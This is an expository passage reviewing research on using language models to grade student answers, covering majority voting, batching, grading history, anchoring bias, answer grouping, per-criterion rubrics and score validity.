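In majority voting, a program grades an answer several times and keeps the most common score. If a criterion is either met or not met, and each run has a 60% chance of judging it correctly, the majority of seven runs is right 71% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time. Voting helps on answers that the model usually grades correctly and hurts on those it usually grades incorrectly. If a model is always right on 80% of answers and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 80% however many runs are counted.

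Frohn's models were close to that last case. Going from one run to seven didn't significantly raise accuracy (p = .379), and no model's kappa rose by more than 0.02. Frohn reports that Xue and colleagues also found no significant gain from voting over five runs of one model, with quadratic weighted kappa improving by less than 1%.

Seven runs also cost seven times as much as one. At the list prices Frohn used, seven votes from GPT-5.4 without reasoning would cost about $22.50 per 1,000 criteria and reach a kappa of 0.714. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with low reasoning cost $3.88 per 1,000 and reached 0.794, the highest kappa in the study.

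Voting did help in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (Korthals, Akrong and colleagues, 2025). The study used answers from 46 graduate students to 130 programming questions, each worth up to 1 point in steps of 0.25. Up to four people graded each answer, and the most common human score was the reference. Three small models (GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-5 nano and the open-weight gpt-oss-20b) graded each answer 20 times.

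In a statistical model of the first assignment, GPT-4.1 nano's chance of a correct score was about 80% for one run and 83% for a vote. The effect of voting on students' overall grades varied widely by model. For GPT-5 nano, voting raised the share of grades within the range given by the human graders from 20% to 48%. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 54% to 52%.

Single runs were too harsh on average, and voting reduced this bias. Voting can do this even though, as noted earlier, averaging doesn't remove bias. Suppose an answer deserves the full point, and 12 of 20 runs give it 1 while the other eight wrongly take off 0.25. The average is 0.9, but the vote is 1. The rubrics in this study subtracted points for faults, so a random mistake on a perfect answer could only lower its score. Voting can remove such mistakes as long as most runs don't make them. It can't remove a mistaken deduction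 that most runs make, and some harshness remained.

### Deciding which scores to check

Korthals and colleagues mainly used the 20 runs to find scores that a person should check. They defined certainty as the share of runs that gave the most common score. On the first assignment, most correct scores had a certainty of 100%, while incorrect scores were spread more widely over lower values. Low certainty was therefore a useful sign of error, even though a model's overall self-agreement is a weak indicator of its accuracy.

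These two findings are compatible because one compares answers graded by the same model and the other compares models. An answer that gets mixed scores from one model is often ambiguous or hard to grade, but a model with higher overall self-agreement than another may only be repeating its mistakes more consistently.

The researchers set a threshold of 70% certainty using the first assignment and applied it to the other four. They then simulated human review by replacing each score whose certainty was below the threshold with one from a randomly chosen human grader. On those four assignments, the estimated chance of a correct score after review was 78% for GPT-4.1 nano, 87% for GPT-5 nano and 89% for gpt-oss-20b. For the human graders, it ranged from 91% to 95%. Across all the assignments, this kind of review would have saved 40–90% of the time needed to grade everything by hand.

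The single models fell short largely because many of their wrong scores were above the threshold. An invented example shows how a warning can be useful and still miss most errors. Suppose a model grades 1,000 answers and gets 150 wrong:

| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs often disagree | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Runs mostly agree | 90 | 770 | 10% |

A score from the first row is about four times as likely to be wrong as one from the second, so it makes sense to check those 140 answers first. But 90 of the 150 errors are in the second row, and a teacher who checked only the flagged answers would miss them.

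Making a model more repeatable can weaken the warning further, because if every run gives the same score, no answer gets flagged, even when the score is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash had a self-agreement of 0.966 in Frohn's study, so disagreement between its runs would have flagged few of its errors.

### Agreement between models

Different models may be less likely to make the same mistake than two runs of one model. Korthals and colleagues tested this by pooling the scores from their three models and measuring certainty across the pool. On the four later assignments, the pooled certainty separated right scores from wrong ones much better than any single model's certainty did. With human review, the pooled scores had an estimated 93% chance of being correct, about the same as a typical human grader's.

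Xue and colleagues likewise found a strong positive relationship between models' agreement and their accuracy, and found that a majority vote across models improved accuracy. But Frohn reports that the average quadratic weighted kappa of the five-model vote was no higher than 0.60.

Some of the relationship is probably due to question difficulty. The models agreed more on items that were easier to score, and an easy item raises both agreement and accuracy. Sidali and colleagues found a similar pattern with people. Of the five medical questions on which the doctors agreed least, four were also among the worst for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o3. Teachers can still use agreement between models to find difficult questions, but getting the models to agree wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

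How much agreement is worth depends on whether the models share their errors. Suppose two models judge a yes-or-no criterion and each is wrong on 10% of answers:

| Answers both models get wrong | Answers they agree on | Share of agreed verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

A verdict that both models agree on is much less likely to be wrong than either model's verdict alone if their errors are independent, but agreement adds nothing if their errors are identical. The models also agree most often in the bottom row, so a higher agreement rate can mean that agreement is less informative. Someone who sees only the scores can't tell whether the models agree because they are accurate or because they make the same mistakes.

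Zhao and Li's results suggest that their models shared some errors. The correlations between pairs of models were about 0.90 to 0.91. Averaging all nine runs from the three models gave an AUC of 0.903, slightly worse than GPT's 0.909 from three runs alone.

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a larger gap, though it covers AI-written responses in global health rather than student answers. The average kappa was 0.90 between runs of the same model and 0.53 between different models, but only 0.22 between a model and a human. The human evaluators also agreed poorly with each other (0.32), so their ratings aren't a firm standard of accuracy. Still, a vote among these models would mostly have reflected views the humans didn't share.

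A teacher can check for shared errors by marking a random sample of the answers on which all the models agree. Marking only the disputed answers would save time but miss these errors.

### Paraphrases instead of repeats

Caspar Oesterheld ran one of the few experiments that compare accuracy with consistency across different wordings, and described it in a post on the forum LessWrong. The models graded critiques of arguments on philosophical and other conceptual topics, not student answers. Models wrote 398 slightly reworded critiques, and Oesterheld approved each by hand. Each model under test then scored every version 20 to 40 times.

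Oesterheld's measure of inconsistency starts with the squared gap between the average scores of the original and the rewrite. To remove the part due to chance, Oesterheld subtracts the sum of the variances of the two sets of scores, divided by the number of runs. Oesterheld then divides the result by the variance of the model's scores across the whole data set, so that a model can't look consistent just by giving everything nearly the same score. But a model that gives many extreme scores has a larger variance, so this division can make it look more consistent than it should.

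Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.38 with error in ranking the critiques (p = .030). More accurate models thus tended to be more consistent, with clear exceptions such as GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model that was among the most consistent. This correlation excludes a Qwen3 model that was about ten times as inconsistent as any other. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.19, which isn't significant, but hardly changes the rank correlation.

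A commenter on the post, whose group also studies rephrased questions, suspected that general capability explains much of the relationship. More capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate without either causing the other. Oesterheld's other experiment partly avoided this problem by testing one model, GPT-5 Nano, with 116 combinations of prompt and temperature. The correlation was weaker, at 0.24, but the evidence for it was stronger (p = .0095). Temperature didn't seem to explain it. A similar test of Claude Haiku 3 with 105 combinations found a correlation of only 0.03, though Anthropic retired the model before Oesterheld could finish collecting the data.

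These correlations are too weak to help much in choosing a grader. If consistency and accuracy both follow roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.38 means that the more consistent of two randomly chosen models is also the more accurate about 62% of the time. The figure is about 58% for two GPT-5 Nano prompts and 51% for two Haiku 3 prompts.

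## Methods that make scores more consistent

Majority voting can make the score of one answer more stable, but it doesn't compare different students' answers. Xie and colleagues required similar answers to get similar scores, so they wanted a grader that could compare them. They argued that human markers remember the scores they have already given, which helps them stay fair. In their 2024 system, an LLM grades several answers in one prompt and then reviews the finished scores in mixed groups. Other researchers group equivalent answers and score each group once, or split the rubric into separate checks.

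### Several answers in one prompt

Xie and colleagues put several students' answers in one prompt and instructed the model to "ensure consistent grading across all students." The model can then compare answers that make the same points in different words, such as "It uses CO2 and lets out oxygen" and "CO2 in, O2 out." Deng and colleagues also put several answers in one prompt, but they instructed the model to grade each one independently.

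Xie and colleagues tested batching on six questions from an undergraduate operating systems course. Forty students answered each question, and the reference score was the average of three teaching assistants' marks. The models came from OpenAI, but the paper doesn't name the versions. This table gives the average gap, in points, between the model's scores and the human ones:

| Question | Plain prompt | Plain prompt plus a worked example | Batching | Answers per batch |
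|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.28 | 3.74 | 3.59 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.35 | 5.70 | 3.09 | 40 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.98 | 40 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 3.23 | 3.83 | 30 |
| 5 | 6.00 | 4.15 | 8.20 | 40 |
| 6 | 11.00 | 7.95 | 11.91 | 20 |

Batching moved the scores closer to the human scores on two questions and further from them on four. Adding one worked example moved them closer on all six.

The study didn't measure consistency of either kind. The researchers reported batching results only as errors or correlations against human scores, and they averaged each figure over several runs, which hides any variation between runs. Equivalent answers may have received closer scores when they shared a prompt, but the researchers didn't test this.

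Xie and colleagues also used the Mohler set of computer science answers, but only to compare rubrics. They had an LLM write detailed rubrics using some human-marked answers. On the operating systems questions, the best of these gave smaller errors than the teaching assistants' own criteria every time. On five of six Mohler questions, however, a generated rubric gave a larger average error than a bare reference answer. One generated rubric for a 19-point question adds 16 points for qualities such as a "detailed explanation," for a total of up to 35. It has no rule for fitting the extra points into 19, so a model might handle them differently for two similar answers.

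In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured how batching affects repeat consistency. Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded 2,000 SciEntsBank answers in batches of 25, then graded them again after the answers were shuffled into new batches. Depending on the model, 11% to 22% of the grades changed between "correct" and not correct. Rewording the instruction or relabelling the items changed at most 8%. Four larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions on this task and a second one. This inconsistency had little effect on accuracy, as the smaller models' AUC fell by at most 0.033 compared with grading each answer alone.

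One student wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance," which the human marker accepted. Qwen3-4B marked the answer correct when grading it alone, partially correct in two batches, and correct in a third. Two students could therefore write the same sentence and get different scores because their answers were in different batches.

Batching may still make scores more consistent within a batch. The batches were random, so most presumably mixed answers to different questions and gave the model little to compare. If a class of 40 fits into one prompt, the model might grade it more consistently than it would in 40 separate requests. In a class of 300, similar answers might get matching scores within a batch but different scores across batches.

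Voting removes only part of the drift. When Xie and Alanwar graded each batch in nine different orders and took the majority, 52% to 60% of the changes between batches remained. They recommend one prompt per answer when answers are ambiguous. This used to be expensive because every prompt repeats the rubric. Suppose the shared instructions take 1,000 tokens and each answer takes 50. A batch of 25 uses 90 input tokens per answer, and separate prompts use 1,050. But some providers now charge a tenth of the price or less for opening text that repeats an earlier request. At a tenth of the price, separate prompts cost the same as 150 full-price tokens per answer.

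### When earlier grades stay in the conversation

A program can also grade one answer at a time but keep the earlier answers and grades in the conversation, which is closer to what a human marker does. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, from June 2026, tried this on reading reports from a graduate software engineering course. The study collected 180 reports, but its history test used only the first 50 and one model, Grok-4.1-Fast at temperature 0. The model graded these reports without history, then with history in alphabetical order by file name, then with history in reverse order. The researchers averaged three runs of each.

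Grading with history, in either alphabetical or reverse order, gave significantly different grades from grading without it (p < .001) and also changed the ranking. The intraclass correlation with the no-history grades was 0.37 for alphabetical order and 0.51 for reverse order. Single runs without history, on all 180 reports, had agreed with each other at 0.67 or better. By the standard formula for averaged scores, two three-run averages should agree at about 0.86 (3 × 0.67 / (1 + 2 × 0.67)). The two orders with history agreed with each other at only 0.53, so a student's rank depended partly on the grading order, which was set by file name.

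The study concludes that history moved the model's standard away from the human one. Of the reports that teaching assistants had graded B or lower, the model placed 42% in its bottom fifth without history, 33% with history in alphabetical order, and 25% with history in reverse order. These percentages fit 5, 4 and 3 reports out of 12, so the evidence that the grades moved away from the human standard is much weaker than the evidence that they moved at all. The model also placed as many of these reports in its bottom 40% with history in reverse order as it did without history.

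Keeping earlier grades in the prompt is meant to help the grader compare answers, but it can also spread a mistake. An LLM computes each score from everything in the prompt, so the earlier grades can affect it as well as the rubric. Suppose a grader wrongly takes a point off an early answer for being written in notes. When it reaches "CO2 in, O2 out", another answer in notes that deserves a 2, it may follow that precedent and give a 1. If it keeps doing so, later answers in notes will all get the same wrong score, while students graded before the mistake keep their 2.

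Xie and Alanwar found direct evidence that a model's earlier verdicts affect its later ones. They stopped their models partway through a batch and edited the verdicts already written, leaving the students' answers unchanged. Lowering those verdicts by one level changed between 8% and 54% of the decisions on the next answer, across grading and a task about harmful comments.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They asked eight models to rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, telling them that each text was a revision and giving a low previous score drawn at random. Seven models lowered their ratings, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowering its by 0.71 points on average. A warning to disregard the information didn't reduce the shift in the case they tested. The effect may be smaller in ordinary grading, because a previous score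 for the same text is a stronger hint than another student's grade.

The length of the history may also matter, since the software engineering study suggests that a long one could distract the model from the current report. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found that GPT-4o-mini's success rate on mathematics tasks was 21 percentage points lower when its own earlier replies stayed in the conversation. In a separate test, where models tracked a changing situation over 100 turns, replacing the history with a verified summary kept accuracy 52 to 59 points higher. Şenol didn't study grading, but a grader could similarly carry forward a short list of teacher-approved rulings, such as "accept notes," instead of every earlier answer and grade.

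### Reviewing scores in mixed groups

In the review stage, Xie and colleagues' system divides the graded answers into random groups. An LLM checks each group for scores that clearly depart from the rubric or are inconsistent with one another. The system can then send the flagged answers back for regrading.

Random grouping may separate two answers that should be compared. With 40 answers in groups of 10, any two have a 23% chance (9 in 39) of being in the same group. Three independent shuffles would raise the chance of this happening at least once to 54%. The system therefore reshuffles the groups and reviews them again, although it recombines parts of the old groups instead of shuffling independently.

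To test the review, the researchers altered some students' scores at random and measured how accurately the LLM identified the altered ones. Accuracy was 0.55 to 0.72 with one grouping and 0.62 to 0.77 with reshuffling, and it rose on all six operating systems questions. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how many scores the researchers altered. If they altered a fifth, a reviewer that flagged nothing would get 0.80 by the usual definition of accuracy.

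Random alterations also differ from a grader's own mistakes. Almost any reviewer would find it odd for a good answer to get 2 points out of 15, but a model that took a point off for notes may well approve the same deduction on review. The study doesn't report scores after regrading, so it doesn't establish that review made them more consistent or more accurate. Even a correct flag shows only that two scores are inconsistent with each other, so regrading could lower the one that was right.

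### One score for each group

Of the four methods, only scoring a group of equivalent answers once guarantees consistency. The method is older than LLM graders. In *Powergrading*, Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende (2013) used software to group short answers from 698 people so that a teacher could grade many of them with a single action.

The guarantee applies to the groups that the software forms, which may not be the right ones. Suppose a group for the photosynthesis question contains 30 correct answers and three copies of the swapped answer, "The plant takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide." Their embeddings are probably close enough for this to happen. The grader scores one member, and everyone in the group gets that score:

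| Answer scored | Score given | Effect on the group |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer | 2, rightly | Three swapped answers get 2 points they didn't earn |
| A correct answer | 1, wrongly | 30 correct answers lose a point and three swapped answers gain one |
| The swapped answer | 0, rightly | 30 correct answers lose both points |

In the last row, the grader makes no mistakes, but 30 students who knew the answer get no credit. Within-group agreement is 100% in every row.

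Scoring one answer per group and copying the result to the rest doesn't by itself reduce the expected number of wrong scores, even if the groups are perfect. A grader with a 5% error rate that scores 30 equivalent answers separately gets 1.5 of them wrong on average. If it scores one and copies the result, it has a 5% chance of getting all 30 wrong, so the average is still 1.5. Accuracy improves only if someone uses the time saved to score each group more carefully. A teacher with six groups to mark instead of 100 answers can do that, and one successful appeal corrects the score for the whole group.

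Spot checks often miss a mixed group. A teacher who reads three of the 33 answers at random has only about a 26% chance of seeing a swapped one. Stricter grouping is safer but joins fewer answers. The strictest rule is to merge only answers that are the same apart from capital letters and spacing, as *SanSi* (2026) did when Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded the answers of AI models. This reduced 39,000 answers to 13,294 distinct question-answer pairs. The rule would never put the swapped answer in the wrong group, but it would also leave "CO2 in, O2 out" on its own, with no guarantee of matching the model answer.

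Whether looser rules for grouping answers are suitable depends on what the groups are for. In *Calibrated?* (2026), GPT-5-mini grouped answers to medical questions by clinical meaning and ignored how much explanation they gave. Ignoring this difference would be a mistake in an exam that gives points for explanation.

*Short answer grading with sentence similarity and a few given grades*, by Desmarais, Bakhtiari and colleagues, uses a few human grades to score the other answers without grouping them. A person marks 15 answers to a question, and a smooth curve then predicts the other scores from how close each answer's embedding is to the reference answer's. Two answers at nearly the same distance from the reference therefore get nearly the same score, which is a kind of consistency. On the Mohler answers, the root mean squared error was 0.72 points out of 5, a little better than earlier systems.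 But the curve gives the swapped answer the same score as a correct one if their embeddings are equally close to the reference.

### One criterion at a time

AutoSCORE (Wang et al., AAAI 2026) uses one LLM call to record which parts of an answer meet the rubric and a second to give the score. For the photosynthesis question, the record could show whether the answer says that carbon dioxide goes in and whether it says that oxygen comes out, so equivalent answers should produce the same record.

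If a fixed formula adds up the points, answers with the same record always get the same score. *SteLLA* (2025) does this with a weighted sum. AutoSCORE instead uses a second call that reads the record, the original answer and the rubric. This call can correct a faulty record, but the student's wording can also influence the score again.

A fixed formula for combining verdicts into a score can't make up for inconsistent verdicts. Suppose two equivalent answers get the same verdict on any one criterion 98% of the time, independently of the other criteria. With two criteria, all their verdicts match 96% of the time, but with ten, they all match only 82% of the time. Some of the differences would cancel out in a total score, but if a student has to meet every criterion, one changed verdict can turn a pass into a fail, and no other change can offset it.

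Wang and colleagues tested AutoSCORE on 6,656 responses from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, against the same models giving a score in one step. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa with human scores, before and after:

| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.681 → 0.743 | 0.087 → 0.063 | 0.704 → 0.660 |
| Science | 0.701 → 0.717 | 0.150 → 0.261 | 0.533 → 0.504 |
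| English | 0.540 → 0.629 | 0.354 → 0.447 | 0.422 → 0.490 |
| Essays | 0.251 → 0.344 | 0.135 → 0.193 | 0.428 → 0.575 |

Agreement rose in nine of the 12 cases, including all the English and essay cases, which have the most complex rubrics. In biology, where the marker mostly counts key elements, the extra step could reduce agreement. Llama 70B's exact agreement with the human scores fell from 82% to 74%. The paper's text reports a 26.9% gain in exact agreement for GPT-4o on essays, but its results table shows a small fall, from 0.280 to 0.269.

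The results are fairly good evidence that AutoSCORE improves accuracy on complex rubrics. The paper also claims better consistency, but its experiments didn't include grading the same answer twice or comparing similar answers. Its check of the model's records suggests that some similar answers would still get different scores. On a sample of science responses, the number of improvements to the experiment's design that the model recorded matched the human count only 72% of the time.

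Other studies show that verdicts on narrow criteria can be very consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of the criteria for AI-written answers about computer code. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 did so on 98% of criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 91% of those written by a smaller model, so how the criteria are written probably affects consistency. Neither study had the same judge give the same work a single overall score, so it is unclear how much of this consistency came from splitting the rubric.

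Once a program has split the rubric into criteria, it can send them all in one request or send each separately. Separate requests are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion can raise the verdict on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested both methods with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The choice didn't change their main conclusions, which were about how these models compare with cheaper classifiers. Even with separate requests, the three models agreed with teaching assistants on only 76% to 79% of the verdicts on students' chemistry answers.

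Separate checks also can't fix a badly worded criterion. If a teacher splits the photosynthesis rubric into "mentions carbon dioxide" and "mentions oxygen", a grader that applies both checks perfectly will make the same mistake as the earlier grader that looked only for the names of the gases.

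## How consistent scores can miss what a student understands

When a student gets 2 out of 2 on the photosynthesis question, a teacher might conclude that classmates who made the same points also got a 2, that a competent marker would have given a 2, or that the student understands how plants exchange gases with the air. These are claims about consistency, accuracy and validity respectively, and each needs its own evidence.

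Suppose two students both write, "The plant takes in carbon dioxide and gives off oxygen." One can use this to work out what happens to the air in a sealed jar with a plant in it, but the other has only memorised the sentence and can't. A consistent grader that sees only this sentence has to give both students the same score, so it can't tell them apart.

### Two ways for a score to mislead

Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two main reasons a score may not mean what it should. In construct underrepresentation, the assessment leaves out important parts of the construct, which is the knowledge or skill it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, the scores also depend on something outside the construct. Messick expected both problems in every assessment, so the practical question is how large they are.

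His definition of construct-irrelevant variance specifies that it is *reliable* variance. If an irrelevant influence affects scores the same way every time, having a program grade the same answer again won't reveal it. Such an influence can make a test too hard for some people, for example when a science test requires advanced reading skills, or too easy for others, for example when a reading test uses a passage that some students already know.

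The memorised sentence is mainly a case of underrepresentation, because the original question barely tests understanding of gas exchange. Suppose the teacher then asks the second student what happens to the carbon dioxide in a sealed jar when the plant stands in bright light. She says it stays the same, because the plant gives back whatever it takes in. Her 2 was still correct under the rubric, and any paraphrase of her memorised sentence would also deserve a 2. The score misleads only if the teacher takes it to mean that she understands gas exchange.

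This problem comes from the question rather than the grader. Replacing the LLM with an excellent human marker wouldn't help, because the answer doesn't contain the missing evidence. A school that reports the score as a measure of understanding therefore can't solve the problem by making the grader more consistent.

Memorised material can also raise scores on longer answers. Walsh and Ivan tested a stock phrase about being respectful because people who take such tests often use memorised phrases like it. Adding it raised the average score only slightly, but the standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests weaker responses gained the most. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the scoring system, which they designed to look for specific behaviours, such as ways of resolving a conflict, rather than good writing.

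The opposite case is a student who understands the topic but writes, "Plant is taking CO2 for inside and oxygen it is giving to outside." This clumsy answer makes both points and deserves a 2. If a grader gives it a 1 every time, the grader's repeat consistency is perfect, but the student's English has lowered a score that should depend only on biology.

Unlike the memorised sentence, this failure can show up in an edit test on wording, because a fluent version of the same answer would get a 2. But if the rubric reserves one of the two points for clear expression, the clumsy and fluent answers don't meet the same criteria and should get different scores. The grader then looks both consistent and accurate, even though the score understates what the student knows about plants.

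Jadhav and colleagues found that models can penalise phrasing typical of non-native speakers almost every time. Qwen 2.5 72B took an average of 0.90 points out of 10 off essays with such phrasing, and Llama 3.3 70B took off 1.35. By the same calculation as for the informal essays, 18 of the 20 essays lost one point from Qwen, and at least 19 lost marks from Llama. As with the informal versions, the content may have changed along with the wording.

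Whether wording is irrelevant depends on what the teacher wants to measure. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call "mathematical power." A teacher can reasonably give marks for expression, but then shouldn't report the total as a measure of subject knowledge alone.

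### OpRaise: repeatable marks that differ from human ones

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, published in May 2026, measured repeat consistency and accuracy on the same essays. The Cambridge-led project used 761 psychology essays volunteered by 125 students at three English universities. The essays came from 87 assignments, including coursework, open-book exams and invigilated exams. Each essay already had an official mark out of 100, which the researchers used as the reference score.

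Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the essays at temperature 0. The researchers tried 27 prompts on each model, varying the detail of the rubric, the information about how marks are usually distributed, and the order in which the model reasoned and scored. They picked the best prompt for each model using 153 of the essays, then applied it to all 761. Because the final results include those 153, they may slightly overstate how well the models perform.

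The researchers tested repeat consistency by having the models mark 100 of the essays again over five days. Gemini gave identical marks 99% of the time, Claude 98% and GPT-5.4 84%. Even GPT-5.4 had an intraclass correlation of 0.97, so the changes in its marks were small compared with the differences between essays.

Agreement with the human marks was much lower. These are the results for a weighted average of the three models' marks:

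| University | Essays | Same degree band as human mark | Average gap, in marks | QWK | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The degree bands are first, upper second, lower second, third and fail. The models and the human markers chose the same band about 44% of the time, averaged across universities and weighted by each university's number of essays. Random variation between runs can explain very little of this disagreement, since the models nearly always gave the same marks when run again.

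The models agreed with one another much more than with the human markers. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, and at least two of the three chose the same band for over 99% of essays, though all three did so for only 56%. OpRaise didn't test whether the models would give the same mark to two essays making the same argument.

Human markers also disagree about essays, but the study couldn't measure how much because it had only one official mark for each essay. OpRaise judges that the QWK at Cambridge was close to what two human markers would achieve, and that the QWK at the other two universities was below that level. The differences between universities could come from the assignments, the students or the marking. Whatever the cause, a good result at one university doesn't establish that the same model will do well at another.

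### Bunched marks and long words

All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. When the human mark was 75, the models' marks were several points lower on average, and when it was 50, they were several points higher. On average, the models' marks matched the human marks somewhere between the upper 50s and low 60s.

A grader can be perfectly consistent and still give inaccurate marks. Suppose it moves every essay's mark halfway from the correct mark towards 60. An essay worth 75 then gets 67.5 and misses a first, which usually requires 70, while one worth 45 gets 52.5 and moves up from a third to a lower second. Equivalent essays still get equal marks, and the essays stay in the right order, but a student would need to write an essay worth 80 to get a first.

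OpRaise compared the spread of each model's marks with the spread of the human marks, where 1 means equal spread. The results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Some prompts included the usual distribution of marks and a warning about bunching, but the models still bunched their marks even with the best-performing prompts.

Even a perfect marker would show part of this pattern. Random error widens the spread of the human marks, and an essay with a very high mark is more likely to have had good luck than bad. If OpRaise's figure is a ratio of standard deviations, an error-free marker would score 0.82 against human marks with a reliability of 0.67. Random error alone could explain a figure of 0.47 only if the human marks had a reliability of just 0.22, and by the square-root limit no marker could then correlate with them above 0.47. The combined models'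 rank correlation at Cambridge was 0.65, so Gemini's marks there were probably too close together.

Stretching the marks might put more essays in the right band, but it wouldn't raise the rank correlation of 0.36 at Manchester Metropolitan.

The models also tended to give higher marks to longer essays and to essays with more varied vocabulary, more complex sentences and more linking words. These relationships were mostly small but statistically significant, while the same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. Vocabulary range was the strongest predictor of the models' combined marks, mainly because of Gemini and Claude.

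This looks like construct-irrelevant variance, but the evidence is only correlational. Nobody lengthened an essay or replaced its vocabulary to see whether the mark changed. Students with larger vocabularies might also make better arguments, although human markers would then presumably have rewarded them too. ai@cam, the Cambridge programme that funded the project, says the models are sensitive to length and vocabulary, while human markers prioritise the quality of reasoning. OpRaise didn't measure the quality of reasoning separately, so this contrast goes beyond its data.

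### How good is a human mark as evidence?

OpRaise treats human marks as the truth while acknowledging that they are imperfect. If markers and models both take a point off clumsily worded answers, they will agree closely, but both will underestimate what the students who wrote them understand. If only the markers deduct the point, a model that ignores the clumsy wording will look less accurate, although its scores are better evidence of understanding.

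Christodoulou and Wheadon describe human errors of this kind in *The black box of AI assessment*. They run No More Marking, a company that has human and AI judges compare two pieces of writing at a time and pick the better one. On creative writing, two humans agree about 85% of the time, and an AI judge and a human agree 82–83% of the time. Christodoulou reviewed the biggest disagreements and found that most came from people pressing the wrong button or being put off by bad handwriting. Handwriting doesn't affect the quality of a story, so in those cases the AI judge may have been right.

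Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that children's AI-judged scores rise with age, following the curve that earlier research would predict, and that a child's scores in one session correlate with those in the next about as strongly as under human judges. We'd expect both results if the scores measure writing ability, but an AI that simply measures essay length, which Christodoulou and Wheadon give as an example of a reliable but meaningless measure, might well pass both checks too. Children generally write more as they get older, and those who write a lot in one session probably do so in the next. Agreement with human judges is stronger evidence, as long as the humans aren't also favouring longer pieces. The company still plans to compare its writing scores with outside tests of reading and mathematics.

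### What models look for

A model can give the right score for the wrong reason. In *Beyond Score Accuracy*, Zhao, Jiao and Xu (2026) compared models' comments with an instructor's on 3,041 answers from computer science courses at a Spanish university. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each received the question, the answer and an ideal answer. The models' scores correlated with the instructor's at 0.79 to 0.82.

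The comments differed more. The instructor pointed out a misconception in 15% of comments, and the models in 5–7%. On the weakest answers, which the instructor had graded 0 to 2 out of 10, the instructor's share rose to 31.5%, while the models' stayed at 5–7%. The models mostly listed what was missing. A similar comment on the swapped answer ("The plant takes in oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide") would tell the student to mention the right gases without pointing out that she had described respiration.

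Zhao and colleagues identified misconceptions by searching the comments for words such as "incorrect," so they may have missed some. The instructor's comments also averaged 59 words, compared with 23 to 28 for the models. If the chance of mentioning a misconception rises in proportion to length, that difference could explain most or all of the overall gap. Length can't easily explain the much larger gap on the weakest answers, where the instructor's comments tended to be shorter than usual.

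The models also gave separate scores for coverage, reasoning and terminology, but these scores rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.99. For Qwen, the other two scores predicted about 98% of the variation in the coverage score. Some overlap is expected because good students tend to be good at several things at once. But with an overlap this large, a teacher who sees a low reasoning score learns almost nothing about where the student went wrong beyond what the coverage score already shows.

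Adding up separate scores can hide the different information they carry. Messick warned that a total lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another. Zhao and Li averaged five ratings, for concept coverage, relation accuracy, reasoning, avoidance of contradictions and relevance. The swapped answer might get 4 for coverage, 4 for relevance and 0 for everything else, for an average of 1.6. In their study, answers that experts had labelled irrelevant averaged 1.57 across the three models, and answers that contradicted the reference answer averaged 1.27. A student who has reversed a process and one who has written about something else could get the same score, though they need different help.

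Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, looked at the criteria themselves. They had Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now old, write scoring rules for 12 middle school science questions. They compared these rules with ones written by human experts, using a match score that is 1 if the two sets agree completely. Mixtral then used each set of rules to score student answers:

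| Rules Mixtral used | Match with human rules | Scoring accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35% |
| Human experts' rules | 1.00 | 50% |
| Its own, after seeing human rules for the other 11 questions | 0.66 | 49% |
| Its own, after also seeing a general description of each score level | 0.75 | 55% |
| Its own, after seeing the 11 sets of rules and up to five graded answers | 0.35 | 48% |

When Mixtral was given graded answers, the rules it wrote matched the human rules roughly half as well, but its accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Many of these rules were little more than keywords. For a question about how heating changes the movement of water molecules, one rule required only that the student's model show the molecules before and after heating. Students who mention the right things often explain them correctly too, so such a rule can reproduce many human scores. It would stop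 doing so if students learned that mentioning those things was enough.

In one of the subtler mismatches, the human rule required students to say that air particles move faster in the heat, while Mixtral's rule required them to say that the particles move more slowly in the cold. A scientist would treat these as the same idea, but Wu and colleagues point out that a student who can describe one case may not understand the other, so the choice of rule affects what a teacher can learn from the score.

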